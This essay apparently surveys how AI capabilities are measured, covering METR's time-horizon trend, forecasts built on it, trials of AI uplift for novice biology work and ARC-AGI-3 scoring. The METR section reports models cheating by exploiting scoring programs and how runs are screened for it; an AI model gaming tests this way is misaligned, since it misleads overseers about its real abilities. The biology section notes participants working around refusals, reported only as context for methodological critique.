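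The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and agents usually finish much faster, so it is not the time an agent can work unattended. The 50 percent success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's odds on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

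### The first trend and its revision

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their 170 tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that if the trend continued and held for real software work, AI would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. They later changed "Long Tasks" in the title to "Long Software Tasks", which narrows the claim.

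In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because an instruction was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The revised suite had 228 tasks. The table shows how the estimates changed for some of the models METR retested, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Original suite, minutes | Revised suite, minutes | Change |
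|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Each new estimate lies within the old interval, but the older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the trend is steeper. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the original figures imply a doubling every 6.2 months and the revised figures every 4.9. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual scores. The estimated doubling time since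 2019 stayed at about seven months, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

METR also moved to different software for running the agents. On the original tasks, this changed five models' horizons by −35 to +34 percent. Some of that was chance, and only GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly differently. Both did better with the old software.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. The results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the curve fitting because the best models could now do most of the tasks.

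### The top of the range

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, took this as a sign of rapid progress despite the uncertainty. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March that forecast looked much too low, although no measured model had yet reached 24 hours.

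METR (2026) described even the revised suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the suite can barely distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. A measurement above 16 hours is good evidence that a model can do most of METR's tasks, but it gives little indication of how much further the model's ability extends.

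METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

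### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a forecast, one has to choose a target length and assume a doubling time. If *H*₀ is today's horizon, *H*₁ the target and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait is

*M* = *d* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀)

A one-hour horizon has to double about 7.4 times to reach one working month, or 167 hours. This takes about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 30 months if it doubles every four.

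If METR's figure was too high by a factor of two, and the horizon was really half an hour, the forecast needs one extra doubling. That delays the date by seven months at the slower rate and four at the faster one, whereas the choice between the two rates moves the date by 22 months. An error in the level shifts the date by a fixed number of months, but the effect of an error in the trend grows with the distance to the target.

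Large errors in the level of a time horizon can still matter to a forecast. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of a working month, or about 15 months away at the faster rate. Starting from the ends of its confidence interval instead gives 5 and 20 months. A line fitted through many models is therefore a safer starting point than the newest model alone, because estimates at the top of the range are noisy.

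### Errors in the human times

Only 5 of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or more have a time measured from people who completed them. METR estimated the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29 percent of the tasks in the whole suite have expert values instead of measured times. Typically, only about four people attempted each task.

The people METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, but METR acknowledges that they come to each task without knowing the project. Someone familiar with the code would often be faster, as the participants in METR's developer trial presumably were on their own projects. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. The horizons would be shorter if they were measured against employees who already knew the project.

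Another bias works the other way, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up would probably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which brings a forecast forward by at most about half a doubling time. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

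This supports the trend against the most common complaint about human times, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on the length of the task. Suppose METR's times were right for short tasks but double the correct length for tasks of many hours. GPT-4's horizon would stay the same and Opus 4.6's would be halved. There would then be 6.7 doublings between them instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would rise from about 4.5 months to 5.2. ErnestScribbler points to another possible error of this kind, which the public data can't test. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the times for those tasks are too short, recent horizons are too low, and the true trend is faster than the published one.

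### Too few tasks, and the wrong kind

*How to game the METR plot*, another critical post, complained that only 14 tasks fell within the relevant range of lengths. If those tasks alone determined the horizon, passing one more would raise the success rate by 7 percentage points. On GPT-5's curve, that corresponds to about half a doubling of the horizon. The real effect is smaller because the fit uses all the tasks. But half a doubling is only a few months of progress, so a handful of tasks can easily change which of two models appears to be ahead.

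*How to game the METR plot* also raises a more serious problem for the trend. Many of the tasks in that range were cybersecurity exercises or machine learning projects, which AI companies train their models to do. The post argues that the horizon measures "exactly what the labs are focusing on" and so is unlikely to generalize, though it does not accuse the companies of chasing METR's results. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not show whether the trend holds for other kinds of work.

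Models can also raise their scores by exploiting the scoring program. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating detected in its review of GPT-5. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and people then review those runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. Undetected cheating would distort forecast dates most if it became more common in newer models, because the measured trend would then be too steep.

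### The fitted curve and the 50 percent standard

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

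They do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' underlying ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The flat stretch also lies far below current models' horizons. But they warn forecasters that nobody knows the curve's shape beyond the longest tasks. Even if ability improves at a constant rate, horizons will grow more slowly if difficulty rises steeply somewhere past 30 hours, and faster if it flattens.

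A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that matters. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth as long. METR replies that the trends at the two levels are very similar, so the choice of level affects the date at which models reach a target more than their rate of progress toward it. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR doesn't estimate the two horizons independently. METR (2026) acknowledges that both come from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80 percent horizon.

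Measuring time horizons at still higher reliability would require very short tasks. On GPT-5's fitted curve, the 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute. A single broken task could ruin such an estimate, so METR doesn't report one.

### Tidy tasks and real work

The largest disagreement is about what kind of work the tasks represent. The tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and they require little contact with other people. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that maintainers would often reject AI patches that passed the tests. In other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

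*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, so high benchmark scores were not enough to meet that standard.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing the companies' data on their internal use of AI with METR-style horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index. For the same models, the estimated 80 percent horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

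A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay forecast dates by 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at seven. However, much of the comparison relies on converted scores in a range where METR didn't trust its own measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that impossible tasks could distort the comparison. If a fifth of the companies' tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never score above 80 percent, and its 80 percent horizon would be a poor measure of its ability.

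Naam also argues that the trend is wrong, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This may be the more important criticism, but the fast trend predicts only about one doubling in four months. A change in the mix of tasks or users could hide a difference of that size or create a false one.

### How AI 2027 used the trend

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research by the end of 2027. The group extrapolated METR's time horizons and expected them to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

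This assumption can greatly affect a forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. That date doesn't depend on the starting level or the target. METR had found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than one such accelerating curve did, though this doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

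GPT-5's release in August 2025 gave critics data to test the forecast. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the superexponential curve predicted an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, reaching four hours would take about 13 months. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than four hours, but only at 50 percent success. Another commenter pointed out that the best SWE-bench score was 75 percent, while *AI 2027* had predicted 85 percent by the end of August. That miss is weaker evidence against the forecast, because some tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, so the highest score a model could fairly get is about 84 percent.

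In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and calculated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario had been too fast, but by less than the gap in 80 percent horizons suggested.

Their later model forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) switched to METR's revised suite and added newer models. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80 percent horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date for an automated coder moved from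 late 2029 to mid-2028.

Most of such a shift would come from the faster doubling time, at least in a simple extrapolation from GPT-5's 25-minute horizon. Lowering the required horizon from three working years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about 9 months at the old rate. Keeping the three-year requirement but shortening the doubling time to four months brings it forward by about 21 months. These figures only illustrate the relative effect of the two changes, because the actual forecast uses a more elaborate model that links horizons to the computing power and research behind each AI system.

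By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which could lead to vastly different predictions. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers, and preferred those based on the engineers' speedup.

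In their next revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They wrote on 10 November that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

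Eleven days later, Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data at OpenAI and Google. The two sides used evidence from different companies, and outsiders can't check most of what METR saw at Anthropic. Repeatedly measuring the same kinds of real work would test the trend better than extending the chart again. OpenAI's internal horizon, starting from 12 minutes, would reach about 96 minutes in a year if it doubled every four months, but only about 39 if it doubled every seven.

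## Studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

METR's time horizons describe agents that work alone, but when companies and governments assess the danger of biological weapons, they usually ask about uplift, meaning whether an untrained person could do more harm with AI than with the internet alone. Researchers can't let anyone try to make a biological weapon, so they measure a substitute, such as a written plan or safe laboratory work. Most of these studies have been small, and several had null results, meaning that people with AI did not do significantly better than people without it. A small study can miss a real effect, but readers often take a null result as evidence that AI doesn't help.

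### Two null results from January 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers and write plans. Some teams used only the internet, while others also had a 2023 language model. The study had 15 teams, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time.

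These two figures imply a standard error of nearly half a point, so the data are compatible with AI lowering scores by about 1.2 points or raising them by about 0.8. RAND wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and suggests that this wording overstates the results because the study covered only planning.

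OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone had five hours for five written tasks, and the graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

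GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard. Experts may have gained more partly because they had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

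OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", and Walsh thought this might also be an overstatement. With about 25 people in each condition, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects, so it couldn't establish an upper limit as firmly as "at most" suggests. The title of a forum post about the trial, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, went further and described an inconclusive gain as no effect.

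### The dispute over many comparisons

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would give a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If all 50 count, a p-value has to be below 0.001 to be significant.

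This protection makes real effects harder to detect. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold would have only about a 27 percent chance at the stricter one. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

Critics argued that a safety study shouldn't require such strong statistical evidence before reporting a risk. A strict threshold protects patients in a drug trial, where a false positive can lead doctors to prescribe a useless treatment, but in a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a danger is the more serious mistake. OpenAI agreed that false negatives could be much more serious here than false positives, and warned against relying on statistical significance alone.

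The correction also doesn't account for how consistent the results are. GPT-4 raised accuracy on almost all the tasks for both experts and students. If GPT-4 had no effect and the ten accuracy comparisons were independent, nine or more would favor it only about 1 percent of the time.

But they weren't independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If a few of the strongest experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on every task, which is one reason to distrust the apparent consistency. Another argument for the correction is that researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data can usually find one on which a harmless model looks dangerous. Testing only total accuracy is fair if they chose that measure beforehand. False alarms do harm too, since they can lead to restrictions on legitimate biologists and make people less likely to heed the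 next warning.

Choosing one main outcome in advance would have avoided most of this dispute, because a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The correction also doesn't change the experts' estimated gain of 0.88 points. Whether a gain of that size matters is a harder question than whether it is statistically significant. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as the threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences weren't significant either.

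### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic also tested whether its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

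*Claude 4*, a technical primer summarizing Anthropic's system card, gives average scores of 25 percent for the control group and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio of 2.53 was just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for this test. If the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. AI clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

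Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Opus 4 with stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and the company could no longer rule out that it needed the safeguards. Anthropic described them as a precaution and said it might return to the weaker ones if further testing showed that they were enough.

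In 2024, OpenAI tested whether the data proved that AI helped. Anthropic asked whether the evidence was strong enough to rule out a dangerous amount of help. A small study can easily fail to show either, so the choice of question may determine the decision. Anthropic's choice makes sense if unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with a missed danger, since the company could remove a filter later but couldn't undo an attack.

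Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether these evaluations show that amateurs could develop a weapon. Grading a plan can't show this, because nobody tries to carry the plan out. This weakens any claim that Opus 4 was dangerous, but Anthropic had based its decision on uncertainty and had not made that claim.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

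*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that used safe materials to represent steps in dangerous work. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, without the models' usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

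The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

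Other results favored AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the core task that most people completed, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, because each task required a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they tested separately would have set the threshold at 0.0125, so the 80 versus 63 percent result would have lost its significance, like the total accuracy result in OpenAI's trial.

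Because there were few successes, the team pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but each step depended on earlier ones, so these results are far from independent.

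### What a trial of this size can detect

Suppose a trial has 75 people per group, and AI doubles the true success rate from 5 to 10 percent. On average, about four people succeed without AI and seven or eight with it. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(2 × 0.075 × 0.925 / 75) ≈ 0.043

where 0.075 is the average of the two rates. A standard two-sided test requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors, or 8.4 percentage points, but the true difference is only 5 points. Chance would have to exaggerate it considerably, which happens about 21 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of a significant result for larger groups and for a threefold increase.

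| People per group | If AI doubles success (5% to 10%) | If AI triples success (5% to 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 21% | 53% |
| 150 | 38% | 83% |
| 300 | 64% | 98% |
| 435 | 80% | over 99% |

With 75 people per group, the trial would give a null result 79 percent of the time if AI caused a doubling and 95 percent of the time if it had no effect. These rates are so close that a null result should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50 to about 45 percent for someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely.

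Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Their trial was probably large enough to detect that difference, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They later calculated that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This figure is higher than 21 percent mainly because they used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

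The same trial gives better evidence about how often novices succeed. Four of the 77 people using mid-2025 models succeeded, which implies a true success rate between about 2 and 13 percent. That nearly rules out the median forecast of 27 percent from a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. After the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging, human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such a small change seems reasonable, because few novices succeeded but the trial didn't show that AI made no difference.

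### Later null results

In an Amazon-led study, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants plan attacks with four kinds of weapon. For biology, 49 people used AI from the start and 90 began with only the internet. The next day, 45 of the internet-only group revised their plans with AI. Experts graded all the plans without knowing who had used AI, and the team found no material uplift from AI in biology.

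The team counted AI as giving "material uplift" only if it improved at least one measure by 10 percent of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The improvement also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. If each of these two comparisons had a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and they were independent, both would detect it only 36 percent of the time. AI could therefore have made a difference even where the team found "no material uplift." For radiological weapons, AI did meet this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and tested the model again.

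Reflection AI drew a less defensible conclusion from a small trial used to assess the risk of releasing its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares plans that novices wrote using Beam with plans written using an existing model, Kimi K3. The company cites the small sample and an outlier as limitations, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Those limitations are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Comparing two models also can't show by itself whether either is more useful than the internet.

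### Is laboratory skill the obstacle?

One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that written tests overstate how much AI helps, because most novices lack practical skill. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten novices without a scientific background on written tasks and 47 with one on programming tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

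That is far more than the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, but it reflects accuracy on questions rather than completed tasks, and the people and the work also differed. The difference supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap is due to practical skill.

Participants' responses fit the explanation better. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. OpenAI had also noticed in 2024 that much dangerous information was already easy to find online. Attacks were still rare, so a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

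In the laboratory, however, more than half the participants without AI managed the most commonly completed core task, which researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that inexperience offers weak protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. They rely on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, which is informative but doesn't measure how often novices would succeed.

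### Were the models or the users too weak?

The other explanation is that trials understate what AI could do for a determined person. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before the practical work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people chose correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if a lack of practical skill had stopped nearly four fifths of them.

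The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, which is 41 percent of that group compared with 21 percent of all 56. The AI models had often given wrong advice. However, people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41 percent even with good advice.

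The participants were probably less skilled with AI than a determined user could become. They had four hours of general training, could use the models only during sessions, and in 40 percent of cases never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful on the one task where they could check this. That is only weak evidence that more effort wouldn't help, because struggling people may ask for more advice.

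In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users. This is compatible with RAND's 2024 null result, which concerned older models. But examples of useful guidance don't show how much more a person would achieve with AI than with the internet alone.

The laboratory trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Both groups had these advantages, so the success rates may have been higher without the ratio between them changing. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. It advises companies to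 develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

The 2025 trial is less reassuring now that models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that later trials could find more uplift. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. But models still have trouble with some ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor but still fell short on some of them.

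Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be a more direct test, but it would need many more people. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. If 5 percent of people succeeded without AI, a trial with 75 people per group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting even the difference forecast for 2030.

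## The flaws that recur and the direction in which each pushes

The biology trials with novices were too small, and FrontierMath had a faulty answer key. Though very different, both flaws encouraged too much trust in a low estimate of what AI could do. The table lists the main flaws in all the cases and the direction in which each usually pushes a finding.

| Flaw | Usual direction of error | Case | Check that exposes it |
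|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks or answer keys | Too low for strong models, too high where tests are lax | FrontierMath, SWE-bench | Review the tasks models pass as well as those they fail, then regrade the same models |
| Contamination and leakage | Too high | MIT curriculum, forecasting bot | Use new questions and block access to the answers |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | ARC-AGI-3 | Rerun with more tokens, better prompts and the tools and memory that users have |
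| Wrong comparison group | Either way (too high for the bar exam) | Bar exam | Recalculate the result against other groups |
| Selection of participants or tasks | Either way | METR's follow-up trial | Record who refuses, and which tasks people withhold or abandon |
| Low power | Too low, if readers take a null result as no effect | Biology trials | Report the interval and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect |
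| Unchecked novelty | Too high | Erdős problems | Search the literature and ask specialists |
| Conclusion wider than the test | Exaggerates whatever the test found | Apple's puzzles, METR's time horizons | Repeat the test with other systems, tasks or people |

Only contamination, leakage and unchecked novelty nearly always make AI look better than it is. Most other flaws can push either way. For example, withholding tasks from METR's follow-up probably hid some of the time AI saves, whereas a survey that mainly attracts enthusiasts will overstate the savings. Low statistical power can also exaggerate an effect, and may have exaggerated the slowdown in METR's original study.

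Weak elicitation makes a model look worse, but if the weak run is the baseline, it makes an improvement look larger. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems then rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But the baseline run had used a thinking mode in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93 percent of the problems. With thinking switched off, which is the default, the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent in an independent rerun. The edit had mostly stopped the repetition, and switching thinking off would have raised the score about as much.

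### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of scaffold

The clearest example of a score that depends on the scaffold is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, takes one action at a time, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private ones, of which 55 provide the official scores for commercial models.

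The score measures how efficiently a system learns a game. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the AI takes *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

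At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the highest of four leading models. A model can score that low while making some progress in every game, so the score doesn't mean it could finish only one game in 200. For example, a model that finished just the first level of every five-level game, in three times as many actions as people needed, would score (1/3)² × 1/15, or about 0.7 percent.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but it asked ten people to try each game and accepted the game if at least two finished it, so a typical person would not score 100 percent. OpenAI later estimated from the public records of play that the human testers averaged 48 percent on the public games. Comparing a model with the 100 percent figure makes it look further behind ordinary people than it is, which is the reverse of the error in GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

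The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the software around it. It had evidence that the two were easy to confuse. Researchers had built a scaffold after studying a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation reasonably concluded that such scaffolds don't carry over to new games. The experiment also shows that a score of zero on the official setup didn't always mean the model was incapable of playing the game.

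In July, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score on these games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

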